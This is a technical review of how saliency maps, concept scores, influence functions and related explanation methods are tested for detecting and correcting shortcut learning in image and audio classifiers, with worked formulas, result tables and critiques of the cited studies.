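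With only the medical concepts, the shortcut network's scores did not differ significantly from the normal network's. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but the result makes sense because a network's sensitivity to the wrist has no obvious connection to a tag in the corner. Tokas and colleagues similarly found that TCAV's scores for ordinary concepts did not reliably fall as a network relied more on a shortcut.

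Another method, ACE, is meant to avoid the need for a list by cutting pictures into segments and using those as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether this segmentation would isolate their confounders. The segmentation separated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

### Tracing a prediction back to the training pictures

Influence functions explain a prediction by pointing to training examples. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The idea is to ask how the loss on a test picture would change if one training picture counted slightly more. Retraining the network once for every training picture would take far too long, so the method estimates the answer in two steps. Giving extra weight $\epsilon$ to training picture $x_i$ shifts the network's parameters $\theta$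 by

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the training data. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence of $x_i$ on test picture $x_t$:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. With loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, training sets $\theta$ to the average of the data. If that average is 3, then $H$ is 1, and giving more weight to a training value of 7 raises $\theta$ at a rate of 4. The influence of the 7 on a test value of 5 is $-(3-5)(3-7) = -8$. The negative sign means that more weight on the 7 would reduce the error on the 5. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*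 (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score marks a training example whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction.

The calculation can be inaccurate for deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a linear model to approximate each network and computed the influences for the linear model, whose output had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

When the test picture contained the confounder, the training pictures at the top of the list contained it more often for shortcut networks than for normal ones. This held for all three confounders, including the blur. An engineer who sees many tagged X-rays in the list might well become suspicious, but she has to start from a tagged test picture.

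A common quality check for such lists also gave misleading results. It counts how many of the most influential training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, on the assumption that a sound network learns about a class mostly from members of that class. The shortcut networks did better on this check than the normal ones because the tag appeared in only one class during training, so a list full of tagged pictures is also full of pictures from one class.

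The maps of training pictures in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* can help a viewer see what the influential pictures have in common. The paper's measurements used small photographs of dogs, ships and cars. The researchers tested the maps by inserting the planted patch into pictures of ships and explaining why the network called them dogs. They too had to know about the patch to choose the right test pictures.

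### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a network that classifies dog breeds. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible confounders and left the other uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, as a control, only the network's predictions. The median ratings were:

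| Explanation | Uninformed: normal network | Uninformed: shortcut network | Informed: normal network | Informed: shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group of uninformed participants clearly rejected the shortcut network. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV clearly rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. Knowing about possible confounders did not help participants without explanations, who gave the shortcut network a higher median rating than the normal one.

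The explanations were still of some use. Uninformed participants gave the shortcut network a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. For influence functions, the drop may reflect general scepticism, since participants who used them also gave the normal network a 3. Users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the normal network 4 and the shortcut network 3, so they distinguished the two to some extent. A median on a five-point scale is a crude measure, though, and a one-point drop could reflect a small or a large change in opinion.

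A rating of 3 means "maybe" rather than rejection, and a hospital might well deploy a network with that rating. Low ratings also don't prove that anyone found the confounder. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, and counting how many named the tag, the stripe or the blur would have measured detection more directly. But the paper reports only the ratings, in a table that does not separate the three confounders.

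Most participants were not the kind of engineers the paper is about. Thirty described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 52 were unfamiliar with the field. Experienced engineers might do better, but this study doesn't show whether they do.

### A classifier that reads explanations

The human judges may have missed information in the explanations. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human judge with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the explained network relies on a shortcut.

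The experiments used simple computer-generated images of flat shapes (dSprites) and solid shapes (3dshapes). The networks had to recognise the shape, and the planted confounder was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each confounder, the researchers trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 normal ones. They then trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 60 networks.

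The design has a basis in information theory. If the judge were perfect, its average loss, measured in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups of explanations. It is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same range of explanations, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The real classifiers were not good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report their accuracy, for which 50% is guessing:

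| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential examples | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

The classifier recognised shortcut networks from their heatmaps 72% to 83% of the time on dSprites and nearly always on 3dshapes. For pictures that lacked the confounder and belonged to classes it never accompanied, accuracy was still 59% to 69% on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in the 3dshapes heatmaps that a person might have used to recognise the shortcut networks.

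This result is compatible with the earlier study. The classifier was trained on 70 networks that relied on the same planted confounder as the networks in the test. It was given plenty of labelled examples, though not the information that the confounder was a square. An engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such collection of networks that rely on it. A more demanding test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on the square or the stripe, then test it on networks that rely on the noise. The paper reports no such test.

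Another doubt about the near-perfect results on 3dshapes is that a network with an easy cue for one class may have slightly larger or smaller gradients everywhere, which a classifier could learn to detect without any information about what the cue is. Detecting this difference would be useful if all shortcuts produced the same one. One could check by training two groups of networks that differ in something harmless and seeing whether the classifier separates them equally well.

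### Why random maps can look good

Cardozo and colleagues also tested the measures from the earlier study on made-up explanations. Ideal heatmaps, which always marked what the network used, scored 1.000 on the known-shortcut measure, and random noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, where lower is better, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the random ones 0.996, so even a perfect method appeared to fail. The second classifier showed a much larger difference, with an accuracy of 82% from ideal maps and 51% from random ones.

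Adebayo and colleagues had reported the opposite for noise, with a similarity below 0.00023 between two random pictures. The formula for the similarity index offers a likely explanation. For two pictures $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a picture's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. If the values in both maps are tiny, the constants outweigh everything else and the result is close to 1 whatever the maps show. Whether noise scores 0.0002 or 0.99 can therefore depend on how someone scales the maps.

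The criticism shows that a similarity of 0.5 has no fixed meaning and that each experiment needs its own random maps for comparison. It doesn't prove that scaling also inflated the original figures. Cardozo and colleagues used a different similarity function for influential examples, and there the known-shortcut measure worked as intended, giving random explanations a score of 0.

### Pooling many maps by name

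Segment attribution tables, the method of *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, summarise many saliency maps by the names of the things they highlight. A separate program divides each picture into labelled segments such as "mane" or "hooves". The saliency map then gives segment $i$, which has $Z_i$ pixels, the score

$$\bar{a}_i = \left| \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{(x,y) \in i} A_{xy} \right|$$

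where $A_{xy}$ is the map's value at a pixel. Averaging the scores or ranks over all pictures produces one table for the class. Because the table goes by name, a watermark that moves from corner to corner still gets a single row. Methods that group maps by position would split it into several clusters.

The average rank of a rare shortcut depends heavily on how the average treats pictures that lack it. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 pictures and ranks first in each of them, while every other picture has ten segments. If a missing segment counts as last, here eleventh, the watermark's average rank is 9, which makes it easy to overlook. If the average includes only the 20 pictures that contain the watermark, its rank is 1. The paper shows both averages, along with the number of pictures in which each segment appears.

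In the main test, the researchers trained several networks on pictures of horses and zebras, with a different proportion of the zebra pictures watermarked for each network. The table clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra pictures carried one. Test accuracy remained fairly stable until 25%, where adding watermarks to the test pictures changed it by only 3.6 percentage points. The maps all came from the same watermarked test pictures, so the rise in the watermark's influence from one network to the next can't be due to the watermark being easy to see. The gradient maps of tagged dogs lacked this control.

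But the researchers had listed "watermark" among the segments to look for, and every picture they explained contained one. The test shows that a table can measure reliance on a suspected watermark earlier than accuracy does, but not that it would have revealed a watermark nobody had suspected.

A second test used photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing. In the training photographs, the setting was correlated with the activity. "Person" should have been the most important segment, but it ranked first in only one of six tables. Background segments such as rock and water ranked high, and they generally became less important in a second network trained on more varied settings. The segments here were named after ordinary parts of the scene, so an engineer could have found the problem without guessing it beforehand, though she would still need to know that the climber should matter more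 than the rock.

### Letting language models supply the names

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) removed the prepared list in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. Their networks classify sounds, so the explanations mark moments in a recording instead of places in a picture. The researchers silence short pieces of a clip to find which ones affect the output, keep the most important tenth, and have six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then looks for descriptions that recur in 30 clips of one class but not in other classes. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

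The team built five data sets in which an everyday sound accompanied the target, such as laughter with applause. On four of them, the network did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so it had learned the shortcut. The largest drop was for liquids accompanied by a woman's speech, where recall, averaged over the target class and all other sounds, fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

The method named three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech, and speech. For birds accompanied by wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which someone would have to check by listening. The fifth network was trained on dogs accompanied by a clock but had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

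Bolaños and colleagues point out that none of the shortcut concepts appeared for networks trained on clean clips. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clips explained for those networks contained no laughter or speech of the relevant kind for anyone to describe. Only the dog and the clock test for false alarms. Explaining the clean networks on clips with laughter would add another test.

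Someone who didn't know the answers would also have had to interpret some odd results. For clean applause, the method returned "explosion", which was a misidentified burst of clapping, and "beep", which the researchers attribute to music that was cut off abruptly. "Crowd noise" was really present in most of those clips, but nobody tested whether the network used it. The method produces a short list of possible shortcuts without needing a hypothesis, but each one still has to be tested, for example by removing the sound.

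### Looking for unusual decisions

A different use of many explanations is to look for decisions that the network makes in an unusual way. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this for classifiers that receive a picture and a text, in *Which Modality Decides?*. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, first searches for a small edit to the picture and the text that changes the prediction. It then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited parts. The picture's contribution is the rise in the score for the original prediction when only the original picture returns, and the text's contribution is the rise when only the original text returns. Whatever remains of the total change is their interaction:

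$$\text{interaction} = (s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{neither}}) - \text{picture} - \text{text}$$

Here $s_{\text{both}}$ is the score with both original parts and $s_{\text{neither}}$ the score with both edited ones.

Suppose the score is −2 with both parts edited, 3 with only the picture restored, −1 with only the text restored, and 5 with both restored. The picture then contributes 5, the text 1, and their interaction 1, for a total change of 7.

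Each input therefore gets a profile of three numbers. The method compares this profile with those of a reference group and flags the input if its 25th-nearest neighbour is unusually far away. An engineer can then inspect the edit that changed the prediction, and no one has to suggest a possible shortcut at any stage.

In one test, a classifier judged chest X-rays and their reports as normal or abnormal. The researchers had put the letters "RVS" on 6% of the training cases, all of them abnormal. The method separated predictions that followed this marker from ordinary ones without error, and the region it edited matched the marker well (intersection over union 0.84). On digits with a small corner marker or a telltale line of text, the method rated a shortcut case as more unusual than a clean one 98.7% of the time. When set to flag the most unusual tenth of cases, it caught every case where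 the classifier followed the corner marker and 74% of those where it followed the text, with no false alarms.

These tests were small, with at most 15 inputs in each digit group and 10 in each X-ray group. InterSHAP, an older method for dividing credit between picture and text, detected the shortcuts about equally well. The newer method's clearer advantage is that it shows where the marker is.

The approach depends on the shortcut being rare. Hasić and colleagues included only four examples of each shortcut in a reference group of 100 or 200, so no shortcut case could have 25 neighbours of its own kind. They acknowledge that a common shortcut may look typical. In CLEVR-Hans, every class 1 training picture contains the large grey cube, so a network that relies on grey would do so in all of them, and none would stand out.

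### A survey with CLEVR-Hans scenes

*Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) also reports a survey in which people judged explanations of CLEVR-Hans scenes. The paper introduces OCEAN, a classifier that splits a scene into "slots" that ideally hold one object each. Two software agents take turns choosing a slot and naming a class, usually until they agree with enough confidence. The prediction is based on the chosen objects, which also serve as its explanation.

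Participants saw explanations from OCEAN, LIME, Gradient SHAP, and Grad-CAM on two different networks. They guessed which class the model had predicted, and rated six statements about the explanation from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 | Correct guesses, Multi-dSprites | Average rating | "Would help me identify errors or biases" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
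| LIME | 100% | 92% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Grad-CAM (ResNet) | 96% | 73% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 65% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM (slot-based network) | 81% | 85% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Multi-dSprites contains flat shapes and has no planted confounder, and the ratings combine both data sets. Teoh and colleagues do not state how many people took part, whether the CLEVR-Hans7 scenes came from the confounded or the non-confounded split, or which of OCEAN's three configurations produced the explanations. The ratings therefore can't be matched to a particular accuracy figure or gap between the splits.

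Guessing the predicted class doesn't require finding the shortcut. If a heatmap highlights a large grey cube and a large cylinder, someone who knows the class rules will answer "class 1" and be right, whether the network relies on the cube being grey or responds to any large cube. They might give the same answer from the scene alone, and the survey had no group without explanations to measure how often people could.

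The ratings have the same weakness. A participant who agrees that an explanation would help identify biases is predicting that it would be useful, and the survey didn't give them a known bias to find. OCEAN's results on CLEVR-Hans3 show how such a prediction can be wrong. Its accuracy fell from 78–82% on the confounded images to 52–56% on the non-confounded ones, depending on the configuration. Teoh and colleagues attribute this partly to slots that mix up size, colour and shape. An explanation that picks out the right cube would look good to a participant even if the slot behind it had fused "cube" with "grey".

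## Training a model on corrected saliency maps

Using an explanation to repair a model tests the explanation more directly than survey ratings, which measure what people think of it. Suppose a saliency map marks a hospital tag. If the map is faithful, training the network until its map no longer marks the tag should also stop the network from relying on the tag. Ross and colleagues start from the premise that if explanations describe how a model behaves, forcing them to match expert knowledge should change the behaviour too. Explanation-guided training, also known as explanatory interactive learning, rewards a model when its explanations match human feedback.

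If retraining moves the map off the tag but the network still relies on the tag, the new map is misleading. A successful repair is weaker evidence that the map was faithful, because the extra training may have helped in another way, such as by making the network less sensitive to small changes in general.

### How to penalise a wrong map

Ordinary training minimises a loss that measures how wrong the predicted labels are. Explanation-guided training adds a second term:

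$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{map}}$$

Here $L_{\text{map}}$ measures how much the model's map differs from the feedback, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that term. The feedback is usually a mask $A$ drawn over each training image.

One version rewards importance in the right region. The mask is 1 on the relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty is the squared difference between the mask and the map $e$, where $i$ runs over the $N$ pictures and $d$ over the positions in each:

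$$L_{\text{map}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_d (A_{id} - e_{id})^2$$

The alternative penalises gradients in the wrong region. The mask is now 1 on the *irrelevant* pixels, and $\hat{y}_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$:

$$L_{\text{map}} = \sum_i \sum_d \left( A_{id} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{id}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{ik} \right)^2$$

Ross and colleagues chose to penalise gradients on irrelevant pixels, which should be zero. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant pixel should be, and it is often small for a good reason, since a slight change to a clearly written seven shouldn't affect its label. They mostly set $\lambda$ to 1,000, which made the two terms of the loss similar in size.

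A model with two inputs shows how a gradient penalty can remove a shortcut. Let $x_1$ stand for the object and $x_2$ for a tag, and let both be 1 for one class and −1 for the other throughout the training data. The model's score, $a x_1 + b x_2$, is then $a + b$ for the first class and $-(a + b)$ for the second. A model that uses only the object ($a = 4$, $b = 0$) therefore has the same task loss as one that uses only the tag ($a = 0$, $b = 4$). But the score's gradient with respect to the tag is $b$, so penalising that gradient favours the model that uses only the object.

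Ross and colleagues tried this on coloured pictures of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could use either rule, but theirs always learned the corner rule. When they penalised gradients in the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. This required masks for about 1,000 pictures, or only 50 if every batch of training pictures included some with masks. With weaker penalties or fewer masks, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

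They also proposed a version for people who don't know which region is wrong. It trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as forbidden, trains a second network with a penalty for using those pixels, and repeats. On the toy pictures, the first two rounds found the two rules and the third did no better than guessing. An expert can then compare the networks and choose one. But the method distinguishes rules only if they use different pixels. Forbidding the pixels of the grey cube in CLEVR-Hans would stop the next network from using the cube's shape as well as its colour.

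### Correct masks on CLEVR-Hans

Stammer and colleagues gave their plain network the best feedback a mask can provide. For every training picture they supplied the exact outlines of the objects in the class rule, shrunk to the size of the Grad-CAM map, and used the penalty that rewards importance in the right region. The new maps clearly showed which objects mattered. The accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

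| | Validation (confounded) | Test (non-confounded) |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, ordinary training | 99.55% | 70.34% |
| CLEVR-Hans3, with masks | 99.69% | 70.77% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, ordinary training | 96.09% | 84.50% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, with masks | 96.08% | 89.26% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the saliency maps improved but the model's behaviour hardly changed. The gain of 0.43 points is only about twice its standard error, and the gap between validation and test accuracy stayed at 29 points.

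To see why, let $x_1$ in the two-input model now be the cube's shape and $x_2$ its colour. Both occupy the same pixels, so a mask must approve both or forbid both. A network that detects "a large cube and a large cylinder" and one that detects "a large *grey* cube and a large cylinder" give the same labels on the training pictures and can produce the same correct map. If their maps match, both terms of the loss are equal for the two networks, so training does not favour the intended rule.

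One could penalise the colour channels instead, but Stammer and colleagues consider this difficult and inconvenient. They cite an earlier attempt on ColorMNIST with inverted colours, where a penalty designed for that task reached 31%. They call this a slight improvement, which seems to understate the gain over the ordinary network's 0.2%, but 31% is still far from solving the task.

The 4.76-point gain on CLEVR-Hans7 is harder to explain. It is about ten times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it closed about 40% of the gap between validation and test accuracy. Because the seven classes are equally large, a 33-point increase in accuracy on a single class would produce the same gain. Validation accuracy did not change, so the masks did not simply make the network better at the task in general.

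The masks may have corrected which objects the network used, even though they could not correct which attributes it used. For example, class 3 of CLEVR-Hans7 requires a cyan object in front of two red ones, and in training the cyan object is always a small cube. A network that recognises this class mainly by the small cyan cube will fail when the test picture has a cyan sphere. The mask also covers the red objects, and a network that relies more on them is more likely to classify that picture correctly. Or the masks may have made the network less dependent on grey in class 1, where it had already partly stopped using the colour. Running the recolouring test on the networks trained with and without masks would show whether that dependence fell.

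The CLEVR-Hans7 result therefore shows that masks can help even when a confounder shares its pixels with the intended feature, but not that they can make a network ignore a colour. Stammer and colleagues had more success with their object-based model, whose explanations let them specify that the colour was irrelevant.

### When the map improves more than the model

CLEVR-Hans has only non-separable confounders, which are the hardest case for a mask. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared separable and non-separable shortcuts in one experiment. They took pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, changed their size and angle, and placed them at random positions on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images of animals and vehicles. The network had to name the item of clothing. Each data set had one of three confounders:

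- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a background photograph from a category that accompanied the item
- a colour cast over the entire picture

The confounder matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In the non-confounded test pictures, it matched in 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

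Their four training objectives come from VisFIS, an earlier method for models that combine pictures and text. All four use a mask of the clothing, but in different ways:

| Objective | What it acts on | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The training pictures | The right label when only the clothing is visible |
| Uncertainty | The training pictures | Equal probabilities for all classes when the clothing is covered |
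| Invariance | The map | Little importance outside the clothing |
| Alignment | The map | A map with the same shape as the mask |

With the ResNet, the objectives that constrain the map increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on non-confounded pictures by at most 1.6 points. Objectives that changed the training pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mainly because of sufficiency. The vision transformer showed the same pattern, though it started out better and had less room to improve.

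Even the 1.6 points may overstate the gain. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights $\lambda$ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the non-confounded test pictures. (An appendix mentions tuning on validation pictures, which doesn't match the main text.) Taking the best of five results would produce a small gain even for an objective that had no effect.

To see what each network relied on, the researchers also tested it on pictures with only the clothing and on pictures with only the confounder. They define foreground preference as the difference between the two accuracies:

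$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing only}} - A_{\text{confounder only}}$$

The confounder always matches the class, so a network that relies on it completely scores 100% on the confounder-only pictures, while one that ignores it scores about 10%. A network that scores 60% on clothing and 90% on confounders has a preference of −30 points. The ordinary ResNet relied more on the coloured square than on the clothing at all three strengths, but relied more on the background and the colour cast only when they were highly reliable.

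Sufficiency shifted this preference towards the clothing most consistently, particularly for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, where the mask can remove the confounder and leave the clothing intact. The mask can't do this with a colour cast, which also affects the clothing, and the gains for the cast were weaker and less regular. Invariance and alignment changed the preference less, and not systematically.

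A further result suggests that training changed the constrained networks' maps more than their behaviour. The training used plain gradient maps, and the maps from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, improved in much the same way. The maps from Occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less, and not as consistently. These three methods test actual changes to the picture, so their maps should have improved as much if the networks had stopped using the surroundings.

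The researchers also tested faithfulness, by deleting pixels in the order of their importance. In one run the most important pixels went first, in the other the least important. Let $p_i$ be 1 if the original prediction survives $i$ steps of the first run and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q_i$ be the same for the second run. The score over $n$ steps is a weighted sum of the differences:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, (q_i - p_i), \qquad w_i = \left( 1 - \frac{i-1}{n} \right)^3$$

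A high score means that the prediction disappears quickly when the supposedly important pixels are removed and remains when the unimportant ones are removed. Cubing gives the early steps far more weight.

This score did not reliably rise when the network's behaviour improved. With backgrounds that matched in 95% of the training pictures, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy and foreground preference, but the score fell for all six explanation methods. With the square, also at 95%, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, foreground preference and the maps, but the score also fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the maps towards the clothing faster than it had shifted the network's reliance. They also point out that the uncorrected network could score well because its maps faithfully marked the square.

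The drop in the score may have a simpler explanation in the case of the square. The first step removes 5% of the pixels, which can erase a small square and immediately change a prediction that depends on it. A shirt covers more of the picture, and a network may still recognise it after losing a few pixels. The score can therefore fall when a network switches from the square to the shirt, even if both maps are perfect, so the drop is weaker evidence against the maps than the results of occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

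### Penalising a region around each picture

A network can satisfy a penalty on its gradients and still use the shortcut. The function $\min(x, 1)$ from the discussion of the impossibility theorems shows one way this can happen. It is flat at $x = 2$, so a gradient penalty there is zero, but the output still falls if $x$ drops below 1. If $x$ is the brightness of a tag, the network can keep using the tag as long as its output is flat at the brightness levels in the training pictures.

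Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, try to prevent this by penalising the largest gradient in a region around each picture:

$$L_{\text{map}} = \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \left\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \right\|$$

The mask $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\xi$ is any change smaller than $\epsilon$. In the example, the penalty stays at zero for small $\epsilon$. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1, the region includes points below $x = 1$, where the slope is 1, and the penalty takes effect.

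This gives a guarantee that the gradient at a single point can't provide. If the gradient on the masked pixels is at most $\delta$ everywhere in the region, then a change of size $\epsilon$ to those pixels moves the output by at most $\delta \epsilon$. (Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser limit.) Günther and colleagues say this kind of guarantee can make a gradient informative.

Finding the largest gradient exactly takes too long for a network of realistic size, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the one that gives the largest gradient, while Adv-R4 searches step by step for a change that makes the gradient large. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values and computes an upper bound on the maximum, though this bound is usually too high.

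The researchers divided each data set into groups, and the table gives the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. The first two data sets have squares deliberately added to the images, and the other two contain real photographs of skin lesions and plants.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy skin images | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
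| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Every version of the penalty improved accuracy on the worst group in all four data sets, although the best approximation differs between them and some of the plant results vary by more than 20 points from run to run. On the skin lesions, the older penalty reduced average accuracy over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues attribute this to the network becoming insensitive to the relevant pixels as well as the irrelevant ones. Cert-R4 averaged 85.4% on the same data set. It also kept its accuracy on Decoy-MNIST when most training pictures had no mask, whereas the older penalty quickly became less accurate.

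These gains are much larger than the 1.6 points that Dembinsky and colleagues found, even with the older penalty, which uses only the gradient at each training picture. Part of the reason may be that the square in Decoy-MNIST is perfectly reliable in training, which leaves more to correct. But the coloured square in the clothing pictures also caused a large gap when it was 95% reliable, so this can't be the only reason.

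The penalties also measure different things. Ross and colleagues penalise the size of the gradient on irrelevant pixels. In the experiment with clothing, invariance penalises those pixels' *share* of the total importance. Suppose the gradients add up to 3 on the clothing and 1 on the square, giving the square a share of 25%. If the network triples its gradients on the clothing, the square's share drops to 10%, although a small change to the square still moves the score as much as before. Ross and colleagues' penalty would not fall. The invariance term was also often much smaller than the task loss, by up to a factor of 100, while Ross and colleagues aimed for terms of similar size. Dembinsky and colleagues found that raising its weight made little further difference to the maps, but they did not try Ross and colleagues' penalty on the same pictures.

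When a shortcut is separable, penalising the size of the gradient, preferably over a whole region, can work well to change a network's behaviour. But the clothing pictures show that an improved map does not prove that the penalty worked. All these penalties also rely on masks, so they have the same difficulty with a grey cube.

### Using explanations to make new training pictures

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a biased network and found that those based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses edited pictures instead of heatmaps.

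A counterfactual explanation is a picture with a small, realistic change that makes the network switch its label. One of their networks had to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and most smiling faces in its training data had a bold watermark. The method corrects such a network in four steps:

1. A program edits each picture until the network changes its answer. A generative model keeps the result realistic, and a smoothed copy of the network guides the edits, so that the program doesn't find changes that look like random noise.
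2. A teacher, who in practice would be a human expert, labels the edited picture. Suppose the network now sees a smile. If the program really gave the person a smile, the teacher agrees and the picture is discarded.
3. If the program only made the watermark bolder, the teacher still sees an unsmiling face. The picture then joins the training data with the label "not smiling".
4. The network trains again on the enlarged data.

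The new pictures show unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, which the original data lacked, so the watermark becomes a worse predictor of a smile. The teacher only has to recognise whether a face is smiling and doesn't need to know about the watermark.

Two of the other methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, also use an explanation, which is a concept vector for the confounder like the vectors in TCAV. P-ClArC removes the part of the network's internal activity that lies along this vector. RR-ClArC adds a penalty to the loss that is essentially the square of the sensitivity TCAV measures.

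The remaining two methods don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced set of pictures, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups where the network does worst.

Delzer and Bender made the task hard on purpose. Most of their data sets had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, with a confounder that matched the class in 98% of cases. Each rare group, such as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The table gives average accuracy over the groups for six of the nine data sets:

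| Task (confounder) | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
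| Tumour, confounder reliable in one class only | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual distillation came first on six of the nine data sets and second on two. On the ninth, the second version of the tumour task, average accuracy did not improve and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender saw nothing obviously wrong with the edited tissue pictures, but concede that judging them takes medical expertise.

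The comparison favours the winner, counterfactual distillation, in several ways. Bender helped devise the method. The teacher in the experiments was a second network trained on balanced data without the shortcut, which someone with only the confounded data couldn't build. A human teacher would instead have to label four edited pictures for each original, or about 4,000 in most of these tests. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse pictures from the original training, because setting some aside would have left even fewer for the other methods. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these pictures correctly, so it could learn almost nothing more from them.

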